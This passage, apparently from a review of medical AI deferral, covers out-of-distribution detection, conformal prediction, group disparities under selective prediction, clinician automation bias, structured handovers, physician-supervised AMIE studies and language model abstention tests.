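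A distance score uses the network's internal description of an image. The best-known version, the Mahalanobis distance, takes four steps:

1. Run every training image through the network and record the values in one of its inner layers as a list, z.
2. For each diagnosis, calculate the average list, μ, and a table, Σ, of how much the values vary and how they vary together.
3. Record z for the new patient and calculate the distance to each diagnosis: (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).
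4. Take the smallest of these distances and defer the case if it exceeds a limit.

If the list had only one value, the formula would be ((z − μ) ÷ σ)², where σ is the standard deviation, so a patient three standard deviations from the average would score 9. The table Σ extends this to many values and keeps the formula from counting related values twice.

A density score estimates how common similar cases are in the training data, whatever their diagnosis. One simple approach uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each patient record and then reconstructs it. The network is trained only on familiar patients, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar one.

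*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that none of these methods measures whether a case comes from a different population. A classifier learns only the features it needs to separate its own categories. The team trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network represented dogs much like cats, and the distance score separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an area under the curve of 0.537, barely better than chance. An X-ray model trained on adults could have the same problem with a child's thymus, because its training never required it to tell a thymus from consolidation.

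Ensembles and density scores have other weaknesses. The members of an ensemble agree more as training data grows, even though there are still unfamiliar patients. A density score measures how rare a case is among the training patients, but the chance that it comes from another population also depends on how common such cases are in that population. In some of Li and colleagues' tests, models that described the training data more accurately were worse at recognising data from other populations.

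Adding an "anything else" category to the classifier helped only when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the examples used to train that category. Larger networks trained on more data did better, but even the largest still made errors that no distance score could remove.

### Tests of detectors on medical data

Li and colleagues worked mainly with everyday images, but the first large test on hospital records was just as discouraging. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, trained models to predict deaths in intensive care, each time leaving one group of patients out of the training data, such as epilepsy patients or emergency admissions. They then checked whether the models' uncertainty, an ensemble's disagreement or a simple density score could identify the missing group. None reliably identified any group except newborns, whose records differed most from the rest.

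The team also multiplied one value in each record by up to 10,000, as a data-entry error might. Most of the models became more certain about the corrupted records, but the density scores detected them.

Results on medical images are better but uneven. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then tested the networks on images that had these additions. The table gives the area under the curve for recognising images with an addition and for recognising wrong diagnoses.

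| Images | Score used | Finds unfamiliar images | Finds wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Confidence | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Skin | Distance | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Breast ultrasound | Confidence | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Breast ultrasound | Distance | 0.77 | 0.53 |

Confidence was little better than chance at recognising images with added rulers or annotations, and a ruler sometimes made the network more confident. Distance was much better at recognising these images but worse at finding errors, especially in ultrasound. The researchers also edited the rulers and annotations out and found that some diagnoses had been correct only because of them. Keeping these diagnoses counts as a success for confidence, although the same diagnoses might be wrong at a hospital that uses rulers differently.

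*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 detectors on 14 datasets of microscope slides, surgical video and brain scans. The unfamiliar images ranged from small changes, such as smoke in the surgeon's view, to heart scans given to a model for Alzheimer's disease. Detectors that lead the rankings on everyday photographs did not keep their lead on these medical images, so a hospital cannot rely on those rankings to choose one. The paper also describes an earlier competition on medical scans, in which detectors' performance varied so much between kinds of anomaly that none was ready for clinical use.

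### Unfamiliar patients the model gets right

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar patients would defer some whom the model could have diagnosed. Ulmer and colleagues found that density scores distinguished fairly well between patients in two intensive care databases, one from a Boston hospital and one from hospitals across the United States. Yet models trained on one database predicted deaths about as well in the other, so deferring those patients would have wasted clinicians' time.

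Emergency admissions showed the opposite problem. When Ulmer and colleagues left these patients out of training, the methods could barely detect them as unfamiliar, but the models predicted their deaths less accurately, with an area under the curve of 0.71 to 0.74, compared with about 0.84 for patients in general.

A chest X-ray model trained on adults could meet all four combinations:

| | Model is usually right | Model is often wrong |
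|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Adult with typical pneumonia | Adult with faint early pneumonia |
| Unfamiliar | Adult whose film has a new style of printed label | Infant with a prominent thymus |

A low confidence score may flag an X-ray with faint pneumonia, and an anomaly detector may flag both an X-ray with an unfamiliar label and one with an unfamiliar-looking thymus. But neither shows that the label is harmless while the thymus misleads the model. To find that out, a hospital needs correct diagnoses for some patients of each kind.

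Another approach is to train the selection rule on artificially altered data, so that it learns which differences make predictions unreliable. Fisch and colleagues did this for a fixed model that predicts lung cancer risk. They created many altered datasets from 6,282 scans, taken in a trial at 33 hospitals, by varying how much weight each hospital's scans received. A small network used the model's confidence and several unfamiliarity scores for each scan to learn to accept cases where the predicted risks matched what happened to patients, and to abstain on the rest.

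The team then tested the rule on 1,337 scans from Massachusetts General Hospital, whose patients and types of scan differed from the trial's. The predictions it accepted were better calibrated than those chosen by confidence or by any single unfamiliarity score. The results varied more than in the team's tests on everyday images, partly because there was less data. The rule can learn only from the kinds of change its developers simulate, and they cannot simulate infant patients by reweighting scans from adults.

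Research on selective prediction when the data changes after training is still at an early stage. In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) note that most earlier work assumed no such change. They propose margin-based confidence scores that can be added to an existing network without retraining it. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) still describes changes in the inputs as underexplored in selective prediction.

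### Conformal prediction: a list of diagnoses with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a formal way to hedge: the model lists possible diagnoses, and the method guarantees how often the list will include the correct one. Statisticians call this rate "coverage", but this section calls it the "inclusion rate" because "coverage" means something else in selective prediction.

Suppose a hospital wants an inclusion rate of at least 80%. It takes nine past patients with known diagnoses, none of whom the developers used in training, and gives each a score:

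score = 1 − the model's confidence in the correct diagnosis

In order, the scores are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85. The cut-off is the k-th lowest score, where

k = (number of past patients + 1) × target inclusion rate, rounded up

Here k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.60. The list for a new patient therefore includes every diagnosis the model gives at least 40% confidence. If the model gives 48% to pneumonia, 42% to heart failure and 10% to a normal film, the list is "pneumonia or heart failure". If it gives 90% to a normal film, the list is just "normal".

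The guarantee comes from how the scores rank. If the new patient comes from the same population as the nine, the new score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It therefore has at least an 80% chance of being among the eight lowest, which would put the correct diagnosis on the list. The model does not have to be accurate or calibrated, although a poor model will produce longer lists.

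The argument fails for a patient from another population. Suppose the adult model gives every healthy infant with a prominent thymus a 97% probability of consolidation and 3% of a normal film. Each of these infants then scores 0.97, higher than all nine past scores. The list contains only "consolidation", so the inclusion rate for these infants is zero. A clinician would see a single diagnosis, as in a straightforward adult case.

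Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only to the average over all patients. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the inclusion rate could be 90% overall but 93.2% for the 950 patients inside the validated population and 30% for the 50 outside it.

### What reweighting needs

A hospital that knows how its mix of patients has changed can correct the cut-off by giving each past patient a weight:

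weight = how common such patients are now ÷ how common they were in the past data

Suppose older patients made up 20% of the past population and now make up 50%. Each older patient gets a weight of 50 ÷ 20 = 2.5 and each younger patient a weight of 50 ÷ 80 = 0.625. Suppose also that the two highest of the nine scores belong to older patients and the other seven to younger ones.

For a new younger patient, the ten weights add up to 10. Past scores up to 0.60 account for 69% of that total and scores up to 0.85 for 94%, so the cut-off needed for an 80% inclusion rate rises to 0.85. The list now includes any diagnosis with at least 15% confidence. For a new older patient, the nine past scores together account for only 79% of the total weight, which is not enough for an 80% guarantee, so the list has to include every diagnosis.

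The correction assumes that the same findings still imply the same diagnosis and that every kind of current patient appears in the past data. Neither assumption holds for infants. Some findings, such as heart size, mean something different at their age, and if the past data contain no infants, the formula for weighting their cases divides by zero.

Hospitals must usually estimate the weights. Srivastava and colleagues describe a common method, training a second classifier to tell the new population's images from the old ones. If it gives a probability g that an image comes from the new population, the image's weight is g ÷ (1 − g). They used such weights to train their diagnostic networks, not for conformal prediction, and referral did not improve in their main tests. It did improve in further experiments, but performance on the original population fell.

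### Groups that benefit less from deferral

Deferral can widen gaps in accuracy between groups of patients. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that deferral could raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy in some groups. This was most likely when a model relied on a misleading shortcut.

Suppose a model has learned to recognise a collapsed lung by the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. Among 1,000 hypothetical patients, 100 have a collapsed lung and no drain yet. The model misses 40 of these cases with high confidence and correctly identifies the other 60 with low confidence. A confidence threshold then defers 50 of the 60 correct cases to a clinician.

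| Patients | Accuracy without deferral | Answered with deferral | Accuracy among answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with a collapsed lung and no drain | 60% | 50 | 20% |
| 900 others | 90% | 750 | 96% |
| All 1,000 | 87% | 800 | 91% |

Overall accuracy improves, but it falls sharply in the group that most urgently needs a diagnosis. Deferral adds no new errors, since the model misses the same 40 patients with or without it. But radiologists spend their time on patients from this group whom the model had diagnosed correctly, and the higher overall accuracy may make staff less likely to question the model's other answers.

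Jones and colleagues also found that deferral helped every group when they first trained the model to be about equally accurate across groups. Developers can do this only for groups they have identified and have enough data on. Hospitals can check whether deferral is failing some groups by reporting coverage and selective risk separately for each group.

Waiting times may differ between groups too. In the liver study, 66% of the deferred patients had less than 5 mL of tumour, compared with 17% of those who were not deferred. Deferring these patients was right, but if radiologists had a long queue, people with small tumours would wait longest.

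### Answering only when a case is both familiar and confident

Since confidence and distance find different problems, Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest using both. The combined rule is:

g(x) = 1 if the unfamiliarity score is below its limit and confidence is above its threshold; otherwise g(x) = 0

One test first removed images with a high distance score, then those with low confidence. The remaining diagnoses were more accurate, and fewer came from images with rulers or annotations. The network also diagnosed fewer cases than with either check alone.

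Li and colleagues found that adding a distance score to a confidence score did not consistently improve detection of unfamiliar images. They tested a single combined score on that task alone, whereas Anthony and Kamnitsas also wanted to catch errors on familiar images. The two results are compatible, but the benefit of the second check is limited by how well the detector works.

The earlier example of 1,000 patients shows how good the detector needs to be. The two invented detectors below each wrongly flag 10% of patients inside the validated population. The weaker one catches 40% of patients outside it, which corresponds to an area under the curve of about 0.77 if both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. The stronger one catches 70%. The calculation assumes that flags are unrelated to confidence and errors within each group, and it includes only the model's own errors and the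 burden of deferral.

| Rule | Wrong answers | Deferred | Loss if an error equals 10 deferrals | Loss if an error equals 20 deferrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 28 | 160 | 44.0 | 36.0 |
| Confidence and weaker detector | about 22 | 256 | 47.2 | 34.4 |
| Confidence and stronger detector | 18 | 268 | 44.8 | 31.4 |

Both detectors prevent errors, but they also defer many ordinary patients. The weaker one is worth using only if an error is at least as bad as 15 deferrals, and the stronger one only if an error is at least as bad as 11. These thresholds would be lower at a hospital that had more unfamiliar patients, or one that could flag fewer ordinary patients without missing more unfamiliar ones.

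A hospital should therefore first check recorded facts, such as a date of birth or a scanner's model number, which can identify outsiders without flagging ordinary patients. If such facts identified all 50 outsiders, the loss at ten deferrals per error would be the 36 calculated earlier, lower than with either detector. The hospital would then need the detector only for differences nobody thought to list, and could set the detector's limit high enough to flag few ordinary patients.

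## What clinicians do when a model hands them the case

Designers of deferral rules usually assume that clinicians handle a deferred case as well as one that no model has assessed. The German breast screening simulation and the tests of CoDoC both relied on this assumption. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested it with 259 clinicians in nine US states and found that it does not fully hold.

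### An experiment with acute respiratory failure

The clinicians read cases of real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, or severe difficulty breathing. It has three common causes, each with its own treatment: antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure, and steroids for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. A patient can have any combination of the three, or none, so the clinicians had to make three separate decisions for each case.

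Each clinician handled nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see a model's scores for all three causes. The remaining 134 saw the same scores, except that the message "the model defers to you" replaced any score that was likely to mislead them. These clinicians first had to confirm they understood that the message did not indicate whether the model had predicted the condition, and that they should decide for themselves.

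Jabbour and colleagues chose which predictions to withhold using the known diagnoses, which several physicians had established from the patients' records. A real system has to estimate which of its answers are wrong, using the methods in the section on learning to defer. Using known diagnoses let them measure how people respond to deferral separately from how well the software selects cases. They withheld 28 of the model's 135 predictions, including a few correct ones to imitate a good but imperfect selector. The table covers the treatment decisions related to those 28 predictions.

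| What the clinician saw | Correct decisions | Needless treatment of patients without the condition | Missed treatment of patients with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The model's answer, usually wrong | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong advice led clinicians to treat more patients needlessly and to miss more who needed treatment. Withholding that advice solved only the problem of needless treatment. Clinicians missed treatments about as often when the model deferred as when it was wrong. The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, while the difference in overall accuracy between 55% and 62% could be due to chance. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in respiratory failure a missed treatment may do more harm than a needless one.

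Deferring was still better than showing the wrong answer, because it prevented needless treatment and made little difference to missed treatment. But a router that relies on how accurate clinicians are without AI will defer too often. Suppose a model is right on 58% of a group of cases and clinicians working alone are right on 62%. The router will pass those cases to the clinicians. If a deferral lowers their accuracy to 55%, the router should have left the cases with the model, even before counting the clinicians' time.

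Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean that, or the displayed scores may have brought some causes to mind more easily than others. For example, if the screen shows a high score for heart failure and a deferral on pneumonia, a doctor may prescribe diuretics and not think of antibiotics. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Clinicians rated cases as slightly harder after a deferral, so they had probably noticed the message.

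Experience with decision support tools may limit the rise in missed treatments after a model defers. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool in their practice, missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% after a deferral. Among the 78 who had, they rose from 35% to 37%. This comparison was exploratory, and the researchers did not test it for statistical significance. The experienced clinicians were also older and more often male, and more of them were physicians. Profession alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because missed treatments rose by 11 percentage points among physicians and by 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The survey question did not specify AI, so some of the experienced group may have used only simpler tools.

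The study has other limits. Clinicians completed it online in about 20 minutes, with no real patient at risk. The cases without AI always came first, so part of the rise in missed treatments could be due to clinicians getting tired and ticking fewer treatments later on. The main results also leave out the other 107 predictions, which were mostly right, so they do not show whether the tool helped overall.

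### Whether to show the model's answer

An earlier experiment on a simpler task had a more encouraging result. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The team used 80 images that a model had deferred, chosen so that the model's own answer was right for half of them. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no information about the model, and 61.9% of the time when told only that it had deferred.

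Showing people the model's answer lowered their accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over images with and without a deferral message, because people and the model tended to struggle with the same images. Where the model was right, most people would have agreed with it anyway, so seeing its answer without a deferral message raised their accuracy by only 5.1 percentage points. Where it was wrong, they were close to guessing, and its answer lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points. Routers like the one Sun and colleagues tested could carry the same risk, since they can send a radiologist the model's answer along with the case.

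The effect may depend on who receives the case. A paediatric radiologist would be hard to mislead about an infant's thymus, but a general doctor who rarely sees infants' X-rays would be in much the same position as the participants who were guessing.

Bondi and colleagues suspect that the deferral message made people concentrate harder. The clinicians in the respiratory failure study also found deferred cases harder, but they did not become more accurate. The wildlife task had a single question, which the model either answered or did not, whereas the clinicians saw a missing answer beside others. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their result would hold for other data or for experts, so hospitals should give more weight to the clinical study.

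Following a model's wrong answer is an example of automation bias. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of aviation, medical and military studies attributed this bias to how people divide limited attention. Explanations do not reliably protect against it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier randomised study by Jabbour's team in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

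Supporting evidence can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them a language model's answer with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Sometimes, though, the physician had answered correctly and the model was wrong. In those cases, physicians kept their own answer 23 times out of 25 when they thought none of the citations supported the model, but only 8 times out of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference.

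Automation bias does less damage when the model is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists lost accuracy by adopting a wrong AI answer in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. The model was wrong in only 120 observations, so one in ten of its errors misled the pathologists. If a model were wrong for 30% of unfamiliar patients, as in the earlier example of 1,000 patients, and its errors misled doctors at the same rate, doctors would be misled in 3% of those cases.

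A hospital could instead reveal the model's answer only after the clinician has recorded an opinion. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded their own reading before seeing the AI's answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer overall. They rarely changed their minds, so they were less exposed to bad advice but also gained less from good advice. This is probably a good trade for a deferred case, since the system has already flagged the model's answer as doubtful.

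### How clinicians hand patients to each other

*Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes a hand-off between doctors as a transfer of both information about a patient and accountability for them. A bare deferral message from a model transfers accountability with almost no information.

Hospitals have standard formats for handing over a case. One is SBAR, which stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. A nurse might phone a surgeon and say that a patient's blood pressure has dropped (situation), that he had bowel surgery this morning (background), that he may be bleeding (assessment) and that the surgeon should come now (recommendation). Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, call SBAR the dominant format of its kind and write that evidence suggests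 its routine use makes patients safer. A model that defers can supply the situation and background, but it will struggle with the assessment and recommendation, because it defers when its assessment is unreliable.

A team led by the paediatrician Amy Starmer developed I-PASS for shift changes. The last column of the table lists ways a hospital could adapt each of the five parts of I-PASS for a deferral.

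| Part of I-PASS | Between clinicians | When a model defers |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | How soon a clinician must look at the case |
| Patient summary | What has happened and the plan so far | What the software received and what is unusual about it |
| Action list | What the next clinician must do | Which questions the model has left open |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What could go wrong and how to respond | What to do if the patient gets worse or nobody replies |
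| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver repeats the main points back | A named clinician accepts the case |

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals before and after junior doctors on children's wards began using the I-PASS handover program. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. Spoken handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

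The study had no control group, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed. But the rate of unpreventable harm stayed about the same, which suggests that patients had not simply become healthier. The hospitals also introduced workshops, role-play and observation by senior doctors, so the study cannot show the effect of the five-part format alone. Three of the nine hospitals had no significant reduction in errors, although their handovers improved too.

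Later research also found that better handovers do not always lead to measurably better outcomes. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found improvements in eight of nine elements of handovers 18 months after orthopaedic departments adopted the format, but no significant change in readmissions. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* notes that whether the format can be sustained among more experienced physicians still needs study. All of this evidence concerns handovers between people. It gives good reason to try a structured handover from a model, but no estimate of the benefit.

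### An AI that takes the history and leaves the advice to a physician

Google's guardrailed AMIE gives the receiving physician a full written handover. AMIE, short for Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, is a research system that uses a language model to talk with patients by text. In the version that Vedadi and colleagues tested, it must not give individual medical advice, which they define as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient. A consultation has five steps:

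1. AMIE asks about the patient's symptoms, medical history and medication.
2. It forms a list of possible diagnoses, which it does not reveal, and asks questions to narrow the list down.
3. It summarises the conversation, asks the patient to correct any mistakes and explains that a physician will review the case.
4. It writes a note with four parts: what the patient reported, measurements and test results, an assessment, and a plan. It also drafts a message telling the patient the proposed diagnosis and next steps.
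5. A physician reads the note beside the full transcript and can edit any part of the note. The physician then either approves the message or arranges to speak to the patient.

AMIE defers every diagnosis and plan to a clinician, however confident it is. During the conversation, a second AI component checks each reply for medical advice and rewrites it if necessary.

The team compared AMIE with a group of 20 early-career primary care physicians and a group of ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. All followed the same rule against giving advice and wrote the same kind of note. Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, each given to AMIE and both groups. Experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and independent physicians rated the results.

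| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

Reviewing an AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. The comparison probably understates what clinicians can do, because they had no training in this unusual arrangement and primary care physicians in particular are used to giving advice as they talk.

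The reviewers' edits improved the list of possible diagnoses in only four of AMIE's 60 cases and made it worse in 13. Edits to the primary care physicians' notes improved the list in 12 cases. A physician's approval therefore does not guarantee better advice, though it does establish who is accountable for it. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that reviewers and raters may have had different purposes in mind, since doctors also edit notes for billing and for colleagues who will see the patient later.

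AMIE's notes had false details or omissions about as often as the clinicians' notes did. In one case AMIE left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then used the absence of that pain to argue against an inflamed gallbladder. Reviewers generally corrected such mistakes, perhaps because they could check the transcript. They also often added a recommendation for more urgent care, whether AMIE or a clinician had written the note. They found reviewing tiring, and AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians'.

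The scenarios used conditions from earlier tests of AMIE and did not deliberately include patients unlike those it had been tested on, so the results do not show whether a reviewer would notice that a fluent, complete note described such a patient.

### Physicians watching live in a Boston clinic

Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center later tried AMIE with real patients who had booked urgent care appointments. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who each had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before their appointment. The analysis covers the 98 who then saw a clinician. This version of AMIE did tell patients about possible diagnoses, which it presented as topics to discuss at the visit.

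A physician watched every conversation over a video call and had instructions to stop it for any of four reasons:

- an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or others
- serious distress caused by the conversation
- a potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop

The physicians never had to stop a conversation, but they spoke to three patients about issues that had come up. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE, which had described a past operation as upcoming. The first two discussions concerned urgency, a subject that reviewers had often added to guardrailed AMIE's notes.

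A run of 100 conversations without a stop is reassuring but cannot rule out uncommon dangers. If 3% of conversations needed stopping, such a run would still happen about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The patients were also a selected group, since clinic staff had judged that they did not need emergency care and the study excluded people who were pregnant or had a mental health complaint. Even so, two more participants turned out during their conversations to meet these exclusions, because they wanted to discuss something other than their stated reason for booking.

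AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients, and its first choice was right for 55. Its uncertainty fell by a similar amount during the conversation whether or not its final list was right. A rule of calling in a physician only when AMIE remained unsure would therefore have missed many of its errors.

The study had no comparison group of patients who went to their appointments without talking to AMIE, so it cannot show whether the conversations improved care. AMIE also wrote treatment plans, which neither the patients nor their clinicians saw. Physicians who rated these plans and the clinicians' own, without knowing who had written each, found AMIE's about as appropriate and safe, but less practical and less cost-effective.

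The handover to the clinic was less dependable than the live supervision. Staff sent each clinician a transcript and summary before the appointment. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 patients and reported that for 16 of those patients they had no chance to read either document. A system that records only whether a note was sent would have counted all 16 as successful handovers.

Live supervision requires a physician for every conversation, so it suits a first trial better than routine use. Vedadi and colleagues describe a compromise at the telehealth company Alan, which assigns a general practitioner to every conversation with its chatbot, Mo. The doctor must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over the conversation. That delay may be acceptable for a rash, but not for a patient with signs of a stroke.

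### A specimen handover

The invented illustration below shows how a hospital's system could hand a clinician the X-ray of the three-month-old boy with a cough, after a check of his date of birth has blocked the software trained on adults from reading it.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system hands a three-month-old boy's X-ray to Dr Lindqvist, the on-call paediatric radiologist, at 02:10. She learns from the handover note that the manufacturer tested the software only on adults and that it has not read any part of this X-ray, so pneumonia, a collapsed lung and an enlarged heart all remain possible. The boy is stable, but Dr Osei, the emergency doctor, is waiting for her reading before deciding on antibiotics, so she needs to read the X-ray within 30 minutes and phone Dr Osei. If the boy's breathing gets worse, Dr Osei will treat him without waiting. Dr Osei is responsible for the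 boy's care, and Dr Lindqvist becomes responsible for the reading when she presses "accept". If she has not accepted by 02:20, the system will page the senior radiologist.

Because clinicians in the respiratory failure study missed more treatments when the model gave no output, the note lists the conditions that remain possible. It leaves out any provisional answer from the software because that could mislead an unsure reader. The radiologist presses "accept" instead of repeating the main points back. This proves only that she has taken the case, and a phone call would be a better test of whether she has understood it. The note is short because a tired doctor has to read it at two in the morning.

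Nobody has tested a note like this against a bare deferral message. Clearer wording may not be enough, since the clinicians who missed more treatments had all confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. A hospital could test the note by randomly assigning clinicians to either format and measuring both missed treatments and overall accuracy.

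## Testing and training language models to answer, ask or hand over

A handover like the one for the infant's X-ray begins only when something stops the software from answering. A date-of-birth check can stop an X-ray tool that has a stated age range. A general language model has no such range and accepts questions about almost any patient. Hospitals rarely know enough about its training data to say which patients are unfamiliar to it. Whether it answers, asks for more information or hands over the case therefore depends mostly on its training and on signals from the model.

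A language model's confidence score can fail to flag an unfamiliar patient. Maximin Lange's team at King's College London and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tests language models on medical cases. He told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that models gave fluent recommendations for patients outside the conditions they had been validated for, with the same confidence score as for a textbook case.

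### Three signals of a language model's confidence

*Stated confidence* is the easiest signal to obtain. The user asks the model to add a number from 0 to 100 to its answer. The model generates that number as text, like the rest of the reply, so it need not reflect any calculation of how likely the answer is to be right.

*Token probabilities* come from inside the model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every token it could write next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

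p(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2, given token 1) × …

In a multiple-choice test the answer can be a single letter, so the letter's probability serves as the confidence. Free text is harder because doctors can word one diagnosis in many ways. Suppose a model gives 40% to "pneumonia", 35% to "a chest infection" and 25% to "normal". The most probable wording has only 40%, although 75% of the probability supports an infection. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) notes that, for medical models in general, the probability of a piece of text is not directly the probability of the decision it expresses. Some companies also withhold these probabilities. OpenAI does not release them for its reasoning models, according to *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026).

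*Agreement* is how often the model gives the same answer when the user asks the same question several times, with a setting that makes the replies vary. Measuring it requires no access to the model's internals, but it multiplies the computing required, and somebody has to judge whether differently worded answers match.

*Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults* (Socrates, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested both stated confidence and agreement on real patients. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reviewed 626 medications taken by 92 older people at an American emergency department and recommended which to stop. To measure agreement, the team asked GPT-4o five times and weighted each answer by its stated confidence. If three answers were "stop", with confidences of 90, 80 and 70, and two were "continue", with 90 each, "stop" would win by 240 to 180.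 Only 47% of GPT-4o's recommendations to stop a drug were correct, and passing its least confident cases to a person improved the results only marginally.

None of the three signals measures how familiar a patient is. A model that has learned to label any pale patch in the upper chest as consolidation may give that answer in all five of five replies, with a high token probability and a stated confidence of 95%. Testoni and Calixto (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that the signals' reliability also depends on the clinical specialty and the type of question, so a threshold that works in cardiology may not work in paediatrics.

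### Hedging in words

Language models can also express doubt without a number. They can hedge, as in "This is probably pneumonia, but a normal thymus can look similar", or abstain and refer, as in "I can't tell from this image, so a paediatric radiologist should read it". A hedge still gives a leading diagnosis, which a doctor in a hurry may act on. Software that copies the diagnosis into the patient's record may also drop the doubt.

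A hedge is informative only if it appears more often when the answer is wrong. If a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and adds "please consult a doctor" to all 100, the hedge doesn't help the reader tell which answers are wrong. If it instead hedges on 16 of the 20 wrong answers and eight of the 80 right ones, two-thirds of the hedged answers are wrong, compared with about one in 20 of the unhedged ones. Counting how often a model hedges therefore shows little unless someone also checks which answers were wrong.

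### Exam questions with something missing

Most tests of abstention take exam questions and remove something the model needs. Machcha and colleagues' test, MedAbstain, uses a private collection of clinical questions and questions modelled on American medical licensing exams. Each question has four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with key facts removed, and one with both changes. Another language model chose which facts to remove.

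The team used conformal prediction to list enough answers to include the correct one 90% of the time, and measured uncertainty by the length of that list. Adding the option to abstain lengthened the list far more than removing the facts did, although missing facts are a much better reason for a doctor to hesitate. Part of the difference may arise because an extra option gives the list one more item to include. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning had little effect on abstention. Alibaba's Qwen models abstained slightly less often with their reasoning mode switched on.

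Human reviewers then judged a sample of the questions with missing facts. They considered abstention appropriate for 77.6% of them, but the models abstained on only 13.2% of those. Of the models' abstentions, 71.4% were appropriate. If these figures describe the same questions, as they appear to, abstaining at random would have been appropriate 77.6% of the time, so the models were no better than chance at choosing when to abstain. Machcha and colleagues' conclusion that models rarely abstain unnecessarily would then be too generous. The sample was probably small, because all three percentages fit a set of 49 questions with seven abstentions.

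Other tests remove the correct answer from the list. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) replaced it with an option to abstain and described the choice as having clinical consequences. Leading models rarely abstained, even when the researchers hid the question and showed only the possible answers.

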